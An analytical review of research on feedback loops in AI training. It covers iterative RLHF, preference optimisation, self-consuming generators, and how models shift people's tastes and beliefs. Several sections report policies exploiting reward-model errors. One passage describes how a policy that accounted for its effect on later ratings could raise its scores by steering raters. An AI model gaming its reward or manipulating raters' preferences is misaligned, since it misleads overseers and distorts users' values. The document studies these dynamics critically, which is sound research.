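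In the example with one number, suppose the raters start at 1 and move only a tenth of the way in each round towards the preference that the original formula gives. They still end up at 2 when e is 0.5, and still move without limit when e is 1.2. After 14 rounds, however, they have reached only 1.51 in the first case and 2.92 in the second.

A developer would have trouble telling these two loops apart early on. In the first three rounds, the raters move by 0.050, 0.048 and 0.045 in the loop that settles, and by 0.120, 0.122 and 0.125 in the loop that diverges. The difference is whether the steps shrink or grow, and ordinary sampling error in a batch of ratings could easily hide such small changes.

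When people adapt gradually, the meaning of "optimal" also changes. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the best strategy in this framework is to deploy the single model with the lowest long-term loss. This resembles the final standard in Carroll and colleagues' list, because anything people disliked while still adapting doesn't affect the result.

### Four rounds with a simulated rater

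Wolf and colleagues apply these ideas to RLHF. They ran the full loop for four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as a simulated rater and treating its scores as the truth. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions with a pair of replies each, and the simulated rater chose between them. A much smaller reward model, with 70 million parameters in most runs, learned from these choices, and the policy then trained on the smaller model's scores. They repeated most set-ups with eight random seeds.

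The small reward model matched the simulated rater more closely with each round, although the gains were small after the third. In the first round, policies that moved far from their starting point had true scores below zero. By the fourth round, policies that moved equally far kept positive true scores if each round's training had started from the original policy. In every set-up, policies still exploited the reward model's errors to some extent.

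Wolf and colleagues got the best results by training the reward model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds. By the fourth round, however, the pool contained four times as many comparisons as the latest batch. When they kept the total constant by sampling from all the batches, the result was only slightly better than with the latest batch alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having more data rather than older data.

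Policies that restarted from the original policy in each round did best. Those that continued from the previous round's policy could not recover once they had exploited the reward model too far, and their average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting also makes the loop simpler to describe, because the next batch of replies then depends only on the reward model.

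The simulated rater never changed its preferences, and four rounds are too few to establish convergence. The experiment shows that repeated retraining can bring a reward model closer to a fixed set of preferences, but it did not test what happens when a rater's preferences change.

### Why the theorem doesn't cover RLHF

According to Wolf and colleagues, the theorem's sensitivity condition generally fails in RLHF, because a small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the policy trained on it, and so in the replies that raters compare. They set λ to 0.0001, a tenth of Anthropic's value. With that setting, if two replies have equal scores, raising one score by 0.0001 can move the best policy from an even split between them to 73–27.

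The penalty keeps the sensitivity finite but very large. If the gap between the scores is the model's only parameter, and the two replies count as one unit apart, then e is 2,500 at an even split. The theorem applies only if e is below 1, because g can't be larger than b. Real training stops well short of the best policy, so the true sensitivity is lower, though probably still far above 1.

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) partly addresses this problem by treating the data as dependent on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. This helps when two networks with very different parameters give the same scores, but not here, because tiny differences in the scores themselves have large effects.

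A loop this sensitive can still settle. If raters' preferences are fixed and fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and the reward model is flexible enough, then with unlimited data it learns the same score gaps whichever replies raters compare, even if those replies change completely from round to round. The score gaps can shift between rounds if the reward model can't fit all the comparisons at once, or if the raters themselves change.

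### What old comparisons can and can't fix

Pooling has a different effect if raters respond to the model. The table shows the model's value after 14 rounds in the one-number example, where the model starts at 0 and raters respond fully in each round. In the last row, raters react against the model instead of following it.

| Raters' average preference | Training on the latest round only | Training on all rounds |
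|---|---|---|
| 1 + 0.5 × model | 2.0, settled | 1.7, still approaching 2 |
| 1 + 1.2 × model | 59, growing ever faster | 4.3, growing ever more slowly |
| 1 − 1.2 × model | −5.4, swinging ever more widely | 0.45, settled |

Pooling stops the swings because high and low values cancel out in the average. It doesn't stop runaway growth, because every new batch pushes in the same direction. Each batch has less weight than the one before, so the growth slows but has no limit. A developer might mistake this slow growth for convergence.

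Reference data can stop the runaway if they keep a fixed share of the training set. If half of the ratings always come from people with a preference of 1 who have never seen the model's outputs, and e is 1.2, the model settles at 2.5. The raters inside the loop settle at 4, so the stabilized model no longer matches their current preferences. In this example, the loop settles if the reference share is above one sixth. In a pooled training set that keeps growing, a fixed stock of old ratings eventually falls below that threshold.

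### Oscillation and collapse without any change in preference

A loop can also fail to settle, or settle badly, when raters' preferences stay fixed. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study what happens when a model's own outputs supply its next comparisons. They analyse Identity Preference Optimization, a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the notation used here, the best policy gives reply i a probability proportional to

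(reference policy's probability of i) × exp(wᵢ / λ)

where wᵢ is the chance that reply i beats a reply drawn from whatever source supplies the comparisons. The loop arises because developers may draw those replies from the latest policy, and may also replace the reference policy with it. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy can oscillate forever if preferences are cyclic, each update is large, and most of the compared replies come from the current policy.

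For example, suppose the raters are the three groups who together prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by two to one. The reference policy always writes the three replies equally often, and all the compared replies come from the latest policy. When λ is 0.2, the policy settles at a probability of one third for each reply, wherever it starts. When λ is 0.05, a policy that starts at 40% A, 30% B and 30% C moves further from an even split, and from the fifth round on it gives more than 90% of its probability to a single reply. That reply is C in the fifth round, B in the sixth and A in the seventh, and the cycle then repeats.

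When raters rank the replies consistently, the danger is that the policy collapses onto the top one. Suppose raters prefer A to B by 60–40, λ is 0.1, and the original reference policy writes both equally often. The best policy writes A 73% of the time. If the reference policy stays fixed, retraining does not change this share. If developers replace the reference policy with the latest policy in every round, the share rises to 88%, 95% and 98% over the next three rounds and passes 99% in the fifth. In that case, the penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round but not how far it moves in total.

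The choice of which replies to compare can also make a policy more extreme while the reference policy stays fixed. Suppose there are two good replies, of which raters prefer A to B by 70–30, and 98 poor ones. A beats each poor reply 98% of the time and B beats it 95% of the time. If comparisons cover all 100 replies evenly, A and B have nearly the same overall chance of winning, and with λ at 0.1 the policy splits between them about 58–42. If nearly all the comparisons involve only A and B, in equal numbers, the split becomes 88–12. As a policy improves, it stops producing poor replies, so comparisons of its own outputs tend to resemble the second case.

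Drawing comparisons from good replies can also improve the ranking. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling rule can guarantee the highest probability to a reply that beats all others, but a rule that favours the replies raters prefer can. Developers therefore have to weigh a better ranking against less variety.

Developers can prevent these failures by strengthening the penalty, taking more of the compared replies from other sources and updating the reference policy less. Chen and colleagues identify ranges of these settings that guarantee convergence. In the cyclic example with λ at 0.05, the policy would settle at an even split if three quarters of the compared replies came from an even mix of A, B and C. The researchers find similar behaviour in Direct Preference Optimization, a more widely used method that also trains directly on comparisons. They report that experiments on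 real preference data agree with their analysis.

### Policies that move on to the next error

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) returns to loops with a separate reward model. Training pushes the policy towards replies that the reward model overrates. Raters judge those replies and retraining corrects the scores, but by then the policy has shifted to other overrated replies. Gauthier and colleagues call the result alignment collapse.

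In their summary, they make the stronger claim that the ratings of these outputs reinforce the errors. That is harder to accept when the ratings are accurate, because accurate ratings of an overrated reply should lower its score. It is more plausible if the reward model is too simple to score every reply correctly at once, since correcting one error may create another.

The policy's replies have two effects on its reward. They earn scores from the present reward model, and they also become training data that change later scores. Standard algorithms ignore the later effect, which Gauthier and colleagues call parameter steering. They derive what a policy would maximise if it took both into account, and propose adding the missing part to the training objective. For a reward model trained on direct ratings of single replies, a simplified version of the extra term for each reply is

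−(r − U) × s

where r is the reply's score, U is its true value, and s measures how strongly training on the reply changes its own score. An overrated reply loses reward, because retraining would soon lower its score, and an underrated one gains. Since developers don't know U, Gauthier and colleagues also propose an estimate based on how much the score changed between the last two versions of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered a reply's score, the reply was probably overrated.

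The first test of the idea was a simulation where the policy chose ten numbers and the true value had a single peak. Under standard training with a small neural network as the reward model, the policy approached the peak and then drifted away. With the extra term, which used the true value in this test, the policy reached the peak and stayed there.

Even without the new method, using a larger reward model nearly eliminated the collapse, and so did keeping all past training data. Keeping the latest 500 examples instead of only the latest one did not reliably help. These results fit the view that the collapse comes from a reward model that can't represent what raters value, or has lost what it learned about it.

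The other main test used a language model with 1 billion parameters, trained for 500 rounds with one prompt per round. Another language model stood in for the raters. A third then compared how the trained models answered 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods.

| Version of the extra term | Wins against standard training | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the simulated rater's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 |
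| Uses changes in the reward model's scores | 242 | 201 | 374 |

The version with the better result had access to the simulated rater's preferences when choosing which replies to train on, unlike standard training. No developer has that information about real people, so the other version provides the fairer test. Its advantage is small, with a one-sided p-value of 0.029 (about 0.057 two-sided). All the training runs used the same random seed, so it isn't clear that the result would hold with a different one.

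The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, as Perdomo and colleagues' theorem does. Gauthier and colleagues checked this assumption at 81 points during one simulated run with a neural reward model, and it did not hold at any of them. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the full one at most of these points.

The remedy also depends on raters' values staying fixed. If reading overrated replies made raters like them more, retraining would no longer lower their scores. A policy that accounted for its effect on later ratings could then raise its later scores by continuing to produce such replies.

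### Stable mixtures of models

Some loops have no stable model. Suppose raters all want short replies, coded as 0, whenever the model's value is at least one half, and long replies, coded as 1, whenever it is lower. Retraining on the latest round then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, because a model at 1 produces ratings of 0 and a model at 0 produces ratings of 1. Values in between are not stable either, because the ratings are always all 0 or all 1. Even if the data change smoothly with the model, finding a stable model can be computationally intractable once e exceeds g / b, according to work by Anagnostides and colleagues that Farina and Perdomo cite.

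Farina and Perdomo get around this by letting the developer deploy a random mixture of models. Each person responds to the model she gets. They call a mixture stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the combined data the mixture produces. If the mixture contains only one model, this is the original definition of stability.

They prove that a developer can build such a mixture with any learning algorithm that has no regret. Regret is the total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same data. An algorithm has no regret if this difference, divided by the number of rounds, shrinks to zero whatever data arrive. A mixture that uses the models from all rounds equally often is then stable up to an error of

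regret / number of rounds

on average over the randomness in the data. For strongly convex losses, retraining on all past data is such an algorithm. In the alternating example, it takes the model from 1 to 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, ever closer to one half. The raters, though, keep switching between short and long in every round. The mixture is stable because one half is the best single prediction when half of the ratings are 0 and half are 1.

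A stationary distribution over models describes where a retraining rule leads. It may not be a stable mixture, which is a distribution over models that no single alternative would beat. In the alternating loop, if the developer retrains on the latest round only, the stationary distribution puts 50% on a model at 0 and 50% on a model at 1. Each model is wrong about every rating it receives, so the average squared error is 1. Always predicting one half would give an error of only 0.25 on the same data, so this stationary distribution is not a stable mixture.

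The theorem makes no assumption about how people respond. The result also extends to data that depend on the full history of deployed models, and to several developers whose models influence the same people. But the guarantee improves slowly. In the alternating example, the general bound on the error is still about 0.26 after 14 rounds, on a scale where the largest possible loss is 1. The algorithms that Farina and Perdomo analyse also need convex losses, which neural reward models generally don't have.

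Farina and Perdomo argue that their result helps explain why common training methods prevent runaway feedback. This is true only in a limited sense, because the result compares models only on how well they would have predicted the data already collected. Suppose raters follow the model with e at 1.2, and the developer caps the model's value at 10. Retraining on all past data pushes the value up to 10 and keeps it there. Over many rounds, the mixture becomes stable because no permitted model fits the data better than one at 10. By then the raters' average preference has moved from 1 to 13.

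## Models in which outputs and preferences change together

The capped example used one number for what raters liked and another for what the model had learned. Wei and colleagues describe both in more detail and let them change together. In their system, people choose among the outputs of a generator, such as a language or image model, and the developer retrains the generator directly on the chosen outputs. There is no separate reward model, so reward model errors, which cause much of the trouble in RLHF, play no part.

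### The two updates

Suppose that outputs come in a limited number of types, such as short and long replies. Each type x has a fixed list of features φ(x), a vector of length 1. People's taste is another vector, w, of length at most 1, and the reward of an output measures how well its features match that taste:

r(x) = w · φ(x)

In each round, people see K outputs and choose output x with a probability proportional to exp(τ × r(x)), where r(x) is the output's reward and τ is the sharpness of their choices. When K is 2, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. If one of the two outputs has a reward 0.5 higher than the other, people choose it 62% of the time at a sharpness of 1 and 92% of the time at a sharpness of 5.

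The developer then retrains the generator on a mixture of reference data and chosen outputs, and people's taste moves towards what the new generator writes on average:

new outputs = (1 − η) × reference data + η × chosen outputs

new w = (1 − β) × old w + β × average features of the new outputs

Here η is the synthetic share, the fraction of the training data that people chose from the generator's own outputs, and β is the speed at which people's preferences shift toward the outputs they see.

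The vector w is a running average of past exposure, of the kind described earlier, so the loop's next state depends only on its current state, even though people's whole history affects their choices. The basic model is deterministic because it follows averages over many people and outputs.

The rule for how taste changes is an assumption. The exposure experiments make some change of this kind plausible, but they did not measure β. In this model people never tire of a style or return to what they liked at first, and nothing outside the loop influences them.

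### An early lead without reference data

Suppose all the training data are chosen outputs (η = 1), short and long replies share no features, and people choose from a very large number of replies at a time. Each round then multiplies the odds of a long reply by exp(τ × gap), where the gap is the reward of long replies minus that of short ones. The table uses a sharpness of 5 and a β of 0.1. In both loops, people start with the same slight preference for long replies, but one generator starts with an even mix of short and long replies and the other starts with 10% long replies.

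| Round | Long replies, even start | Gap | Long replies, 10% start | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.10 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 62% | 0.11 | 15% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.15 | 17% | −0.05 |
| 3 | 86% | 0.21 | 14% | −0.11 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.35 | 3% | −0.26 |

In the second loop, the share of long replies grows for two rounds. But people are still reading mostly short replies, and they come to prefer them before long ones become as common. The loop ends with only short replies and people who prefer them.

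If taste stayed fixed, long replies would win in both loops, because their odds would rise by 65% every round. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, credit the general version of this result to a 2024 paper by Ferbach and colleagues. With fixed tastes and no reference data, the average reward rises each round until the generator writes only the outputs with the highest reward. The generator's starting mix affects this outcome only if it lacks the best output, or if several outputs tie for the highest reward, in which case they keep their original proportions.

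When people's tastes change, the loop can end with any type of output. Wei and colleagues prove that a generator that writes only one type, paired with people whose taste matches it exactly, is a fixed point. They also prove that a type takes over if it starts far enough ahead. For types with no features in common, the theorem requires that the type make up more than 87.5% of the outputs at the start and that people's taste already be close to it. They describe the result more broadly, saying that whichever output has an initial advantage eventually wins. The example fits that description, but the theorem covers only large leads.

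An even split between types that people like equally is also a fixed point, though an unstable one, because any small imbalance grows. But if two types have identical features, people can't tell them apart, and neither displaces the other.

### Raters who disagree

This model gives everybody the same taste vector, but real raters differ. Zhao and colleagues study the same retraining with tastes that vary between people but stay fixed over time. They add random variation to the reward of each output that people see, and the average reward still rises until only the top outputs remain. When people choose from very many outputs, the top output is the one with the highest average of exp(reward), so strong liking by a minority can outweigh mild liking by everyone. Suppose everybody gives reply A a reward of 1, so its average exp(reward) is 2.7. If 80% give reply B a reward of 0 and 20% give it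 3, B's average is 4.8, and B takes over although 80% of people prefer A.

This limit is also sensitive to small changes in the rewards. If long replies have a reward of 0.50 and short ones 0.49, the generator ends up writing only long replies, but lowering the reward for long replies to 0.48 would make it write only short ones. Zhao and colleagues prove that, without reference data, arbitrarily small errors in the rewards can replace the entire final output in this way.

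The random variation in people's preferences is drawn afresh for each output shown, so no one has a consistent taste. The result is different when groups have lasting preferences. Suppose 60% of people always give long replies a reward 1 higher than short ones, the other 40% always do the reverse, and the sharpness is 1. Then neither style dies out, and the generator settles at about 72% long replies. When short replies become rare, the people who like them pick them so often that the share of short replies grows again.

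Wei and colleagues sketch an extension with several groups and ask whether the groups' tastes would stay different. If all the groups have the same β, their tastes converge, because every group moves the same fraction of the way towards the same average output each round. The difference between any two groups shrinks by that fraction, so with a β of 0.01 it halves about every 69 rounds. Disagreement between groups that share a generator can therefore protect variety only for a while.

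The developer's taste can also differ from the public's. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models a developer who selects outputs for training and a public that then selects which of the new generator's outputs to keep and share. Both tastes are fixed. The paper claims that if the two sides share some favourite outputs, only those survive, and that otherwise the developer's favourites survive and the public chooses among them.

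The second claim is hard to reconcile with the paper's equations. In the equations as written, the next generator depends only on the developer's selection, so the public has no influence on it. If the developer instead selected from what the public had kept, with many outputs to choose from, each cycle would multiply an output's odds by the exponential of the sum of the two sides' rewards. Shared favourites would then win, as claimed. If there were no shared favourites, the result would be a compromise. For example, an output that both sides rate at 0.9 would beat one that the developer rates at 1 and the public at 0.

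### How much reference data gives a single outcome

In the example with two reply styles, adding some reference data limits lock-in, and adding enough removes it. Suppose half of the training data is a fixed, even mix of long and short replies. Both loops in the table then end at 73% long replies, because the reference data pull the generator back towards an even mix before people's taste has moved far. If people had started with an equally slight preference for short replies, the loop would have ended at 73% short replies. The starting preference still determines which style dominates, but neither style takes over completely.

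With 80% reference data, the loop converges to an even split from any starting point. A small tilt away from the even split fades if the synthetic share is below 2 / (2 + τ) and grows if it is above. This threshold is about 29% when the sharpness τ is 5.

Wei and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind. The update is a contraction, and so leads to a single end state, if

η < 1 / (Lp + 2 × Lw)

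Lp limits how much the chosen outputs can change when the generator's mix changes, and Lw limits how much they can change when people's taste does. The paper gives these limits as

Lp = 2 × exp(2τ) × (2 + exp(2τ))

Lw = 2τ × exp(4τ)

With fixed tastes the term 2 × Lw drops out, so it is the price of letting tastes move.

The guarantee holds only if almost all the training data is reference data. At a sharpness of 1, Lp is about 139 and Lw about 109, so the synthetic share must stay below 0.28%. At a sharpness of 5, which the paper's experiments use, it must stay below about one training example in ten billion.

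Much of this caution comes from loose limits. Suppose two generators differ in a share d of their outputs. A set of K outputs then contains a difference with a probability of at most K × d, so K can replace Lp. This is why Zhao and colleagues can prove convergence for fixed tastes whenever the synthetic share is below 1/K, which is one half when people compare pairs. Similarly, if people's taste moves by a distance d, at most τ × d / 2 of their choices can change, so τ/2 can replace Lw. With these two limits, the same proof guarantees a single end state if

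η < 1 / (K + τ)

| Sharpness | Wei and colleagues' guarantee | Tighter guarantee for pairs | Actual threshold for two styles and many outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28% | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | about 0.00000001% | 14% | 29% |

The tighter guarantee covers pairs, the usual format for annotators, but it becomes useless when people choose from very many outputs, because K is then too large. For that case, Zhao and colleagues show separately that if tastes are fixed, any positive share of reference data is enough, provided the data include some of the outputs people like best. This result does not hold for changing tastes, because in the example with two styles, a loop with half reference data can still end in two different ways.

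### What the single outcome is

At the end state, w equals the average features of the generator's outputs, so people like what they are used to seeing. This end state depends on the reference data, but not on people's original taste or the original generator. If nearly all the training data are reference data and 80% of those are long replies, people end up preferring long replies even if they all preferred short ones at first.

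Reference data therefore stabilise the loop by letting whoever assembles them determine its outcome. The data preserve people's original preferences only to the extent that they reflect those preferences. Data on choices people made before the loop began would do this, provided they represent different groups fairly.

Wei and colleagues model taste as responding to average output, and leave open what happens if a person responds to the particular outputs she sees. Their proof extends to the simplest such case, where one taste vector moves towards a single random output each round. Two copies of the loop can draw the same output whenever their generators' mixes overlap, and the expected distance between their tastes then obeys the same inequality. Under the same condition on η, this random loop converges to a single stationary distribution, as the Markov-chain argument implies.

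### What the experiments tested

Wei and colleagues tested their theory on real generators with simulated people. In the main experiment, an image model produced 10,000 pictures per round in ten categories, such as airplanes, cats and frogs. The researchers used a formula with a sharpness of 5 to select 5,000 of them, then retrained the model on these, either alone or together with real photographs. They repeated this for 20 rounds with a β of 0.01.

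When the simulated taste initially favored only airplanes and there were no reference data, airplanes rose from about 10% of the pictures to over 95%. Cats became dominant when the initial taste was for cats. When 90% of the training data came from an even mix of real photographs, the ten categories stayed close to equal with either starting taste. Each setting of the main experiment was run only once, but three repeated runs with another image model gave nearly identical results, with airplanes at 58–59% after ten rounds.

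The results show lock-in of outputs more clearly than any change of taste. With a β of 0.01, taste can move at most 18% of the way to a fixed target in 20 rounds, because 0.99^20 is about 0.82. The simulated people's taste favored airplanes from the start and had little to shift it, so the generator came to match what they already wanted. Wei and colleagues say that at this β the reference share drives the differences between runs, and w changes in much the same way in all of them.

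In their run with a β of 0.3, a more impressionable audience delayed lock-in. Taste first moved towards the generator's varied output, which weakened the preference for airplanes. Airplanes became more common anyway, and as they did, taste turned back towards them and the takeover continued, though more slowly.

The stability at a synthetic share of 10% is also a weak test of the theorem. That share is about a billion times the largest share the paper's guarantee covers. Nine tenths of the training data were the same in both runs, so with perfect training the outputs could not have differed by more than 10 percentage points, however differently the simulated people chose. The simulated people's tastes were still about 80% as far apart after 20 rounds as at the start. Those tastes would need about 230 rounds to cover 90% of the distance to a fixed target.

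Training also changed the generator more slowly than the equations predicted. A sharpness of 5 multiplies the odds of an airplane by up to 148, which should have raised the share of airplanes from 10% to about 94% in a single round. The real generator took most of the experiment to reach that share. Keeping half of the candidates limits how selective a round can be, and brief retraining moves a model only part of the way towards its new data. Even when the theory gets the direction right, its round counts therefore can't be used as forecasts for a real system.

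The team also ran the loop on GPT-2, an early language model, with news items in four categories. Without reference data, sport rose above 90% in ten rounds. But GPT-2's output was uneven even when it was trained only on reference data split equally among the categories, so the reference mix didn't fully determine the mix of its output.

### Choosing reference data to protect variety

Because reference data shape the outcome, Wei and colleagues propose choosing them deliberately. The developer specifies which features to protect and what each type of example costs to collect, and an algorithm finds the cheapest mix that keeps those features above a minimum. In their test, the simulated people preferred airplanes, but frogs, horses, ships and trucks each had to make up at least 8% of the pictures.

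| Reference data | Share of training data | Lowest protected category | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 50% | 5.9% | 41,000 |
| Even mix | 80% | 9.7% | 65,600 |
| Designed mix | 33% | 8.4% | 44,043 |

The designed mix consists almost entirely of the four protected categories, at about 24% each. Because the mix makes up a third of the training data, it keeps each category at its minimum of about 8% even if people never choose it. This floor holds in every round, whether or not the loop settles, as long as the generator reproduces its training data.

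With GPT-2, the method produced slightly less world news than intended, 14.0% of the output against a target of 15%, even though the team had raised the target in its calculation to allow for imperfect training. The method also leaves the most contestable decision, which features to protect, to the developer. Wei and colleagues point out that somebody could use the method to filter out particular content.

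### Beliefs that return as evidence

Qiu and colleagues study a similar loop in which people's beliefs change instead of their tastes. In their model, a group of people and one AI system all estimate an unknown number. Each round, every person takes a new measurement and combines their own measurements with the AI's latest estimate. The AI forms its estimate from everyone's estimates, so it already reflects each person's earlier measurements. People don't correct for this, so they count those measurements again.

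Whether this matters depends on a product:

number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI

Trust here is the weight that one side gives to the other's stated confidence. Each time an old opinion travels from the people to the AI and back, its total weight is multiplied by the product of the number of people and the two sides' trust levels. If this product is above 1, old opinions gain weight exponentially, while the weight of new measurements grows only steadily. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group's estimate then has no chance of converging to the true value. If the product is 1 or less, the estimate converges to the true value. With 100 people, the product reaches 1 when trust is 10% on each side.

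They call the first outcome lock-in to a false belief, but they count an error of any size as false. With 100 people and a product of 1.1, the final estimate would typically be off by about 2% of the error in one person's single measurement. Even with full trust on both sides, it would be off by only about 10% of that error. The more serious problem is that the group becomes so confident that later measurements barely count, so it could not correct itself if the true number changed. Any bias shared by the early measurements would also remain. Preferences have no true number, and the closest equivalent would be people's tastes before the loop.

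The researchers also simulated the loop in text using GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI language model. The model played 100 people with opinions on a contested topic, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, and an authority that summarised all their opinions. In each round, the simulated people consulted the authority and revised their views. On all four topics tested, the opinions became less varied and clustered near one end of the scale.

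The simulation shows how the mechanism could operate, but it is weak evidence about people. The instructions specified how much each character should trust the authority, the characters received no outside evidence, and a single language model's habits of revising text affected every part. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation is much simpler than real use.

### Chatbot conversations before and after an update

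Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and measured diversity by how distantly two randomly chosen concepts were related. The main analysis covered concepts about morality, politics or religion.

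They tested two predictions. The first was that diversity would fall over time. It fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo, the cheaper model. The second was that the trend would turn downwards whenever a new version, trained on more recent human data, replaced an old one. On the main measure this happened at all three updates in the data, but on other measures the result for one update was ambiguous.

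The researchers then followed the most active 1% of users to check whether the same individuals had changed. All six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The p-value for the main measure was 0.07.

A feedback loop could produce this pattern, but so could several other things. Users may have moved some kinds of tasks from one model to another, as Qiu and colleagues suggest for the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo. Part of the GPT-4 data is missing for four months. A new version may also answer differently, which would change what people write next even if its makers hadn't trained it on users' writing. The statistical method detects a sudden bend in a trend, and other events around the same date can produce a bend that looks like an effect of the update. Qiu and colleagues say they don't yet know why diversity dropped.

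Less varied messages also don't show that people's values have become more alike, because people may just be using the chatbot for fewer purposes. To test for a loop, a company could give randomly chosen users a version trained on recent user data and others an equally capable version trained only on older data. Comparing the opinions the two groups express outside the chatbot would separate the effect of the loop from the effect of a new model.

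### Assistants that hold people to past values

In the models so far, harm comes from an AI system that moves people. Tomašev and colleagues instead model the danger mentioned earlier, that personal assistants may hold people to their past values while society changes. Each person has values V, and her assistant keeps a record M of what it takes those values to be. Circumstances favour a third set of values, E, which shifts over time. For example, E might move as a country goes from farming to industry. Without the model's terms for social influence and random exploration, one round is

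new M = M + u × (V − M)

new V = V + a × (M − V) + h × (E − V)

where u is how quickly the assistant updates its record, a is how strongly it draws the person towards that record, and h is how quickly she learns from experience. Tomašev and colleagues call a the alignment strength, because an assistant that sticks closely to its record of a person's values also has more influence on them.

If E stays still, both V and M end up there. A strong assistant only delays this. Suppose E jumps to a new position, and h and u are both 0.1. Without the assistant's pull, the person is halfway to the new position after 7 rounds. With an alignment strength of 0.5, she needs 38. If E moves at a steady speed, the delay never ends, and the distance between her values and E settles at

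(speed of E / h) × (1 + a / u)

With the same numbers, she stays 10 rounds behind without the assistant's pull and 60 rounds behind with it. An assistant that updated its record faster, with u at 0.5, would cut the lag to 20 rounds. The harm comes from a strong pull towards an outdated record, and an assistant can avoid it by pulling less or updating faster. Tomašev and colleagues likewise recommend alignment that adapts.

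Like the generator's reference data, experience comes from outside the loop and keeps drawing it back. If h is zero, the person and the assistant influence only each other, and they converge on a point that depends on where both started. If a is 0.5 and u is 0.1, the person moves five sixths of the way towards the assistant's first record of her values, even if that record was wrong.

Whether falling behind counts as harm depends on E. The model assumes that one set of values suits the circumstances best, and it measures people's success by how close they are to it. An assistant that slowed people's adjustment to a cruel new norm would therefore score badly. Tomašev and colleagues stress that this is not an ethical claim, and that resisting a social change can be morally right.

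The model also includes what the researchers call a trust trap. People use their assistant more when its record matches their values, whether or not those values still suit their circumstances. If a person's values and the assistant's record become outdated in the same way, they still match, and the person keeps using the assistant. Developers who judged the assistant by that person's ratings or frequency of use would find no sign of a problem.
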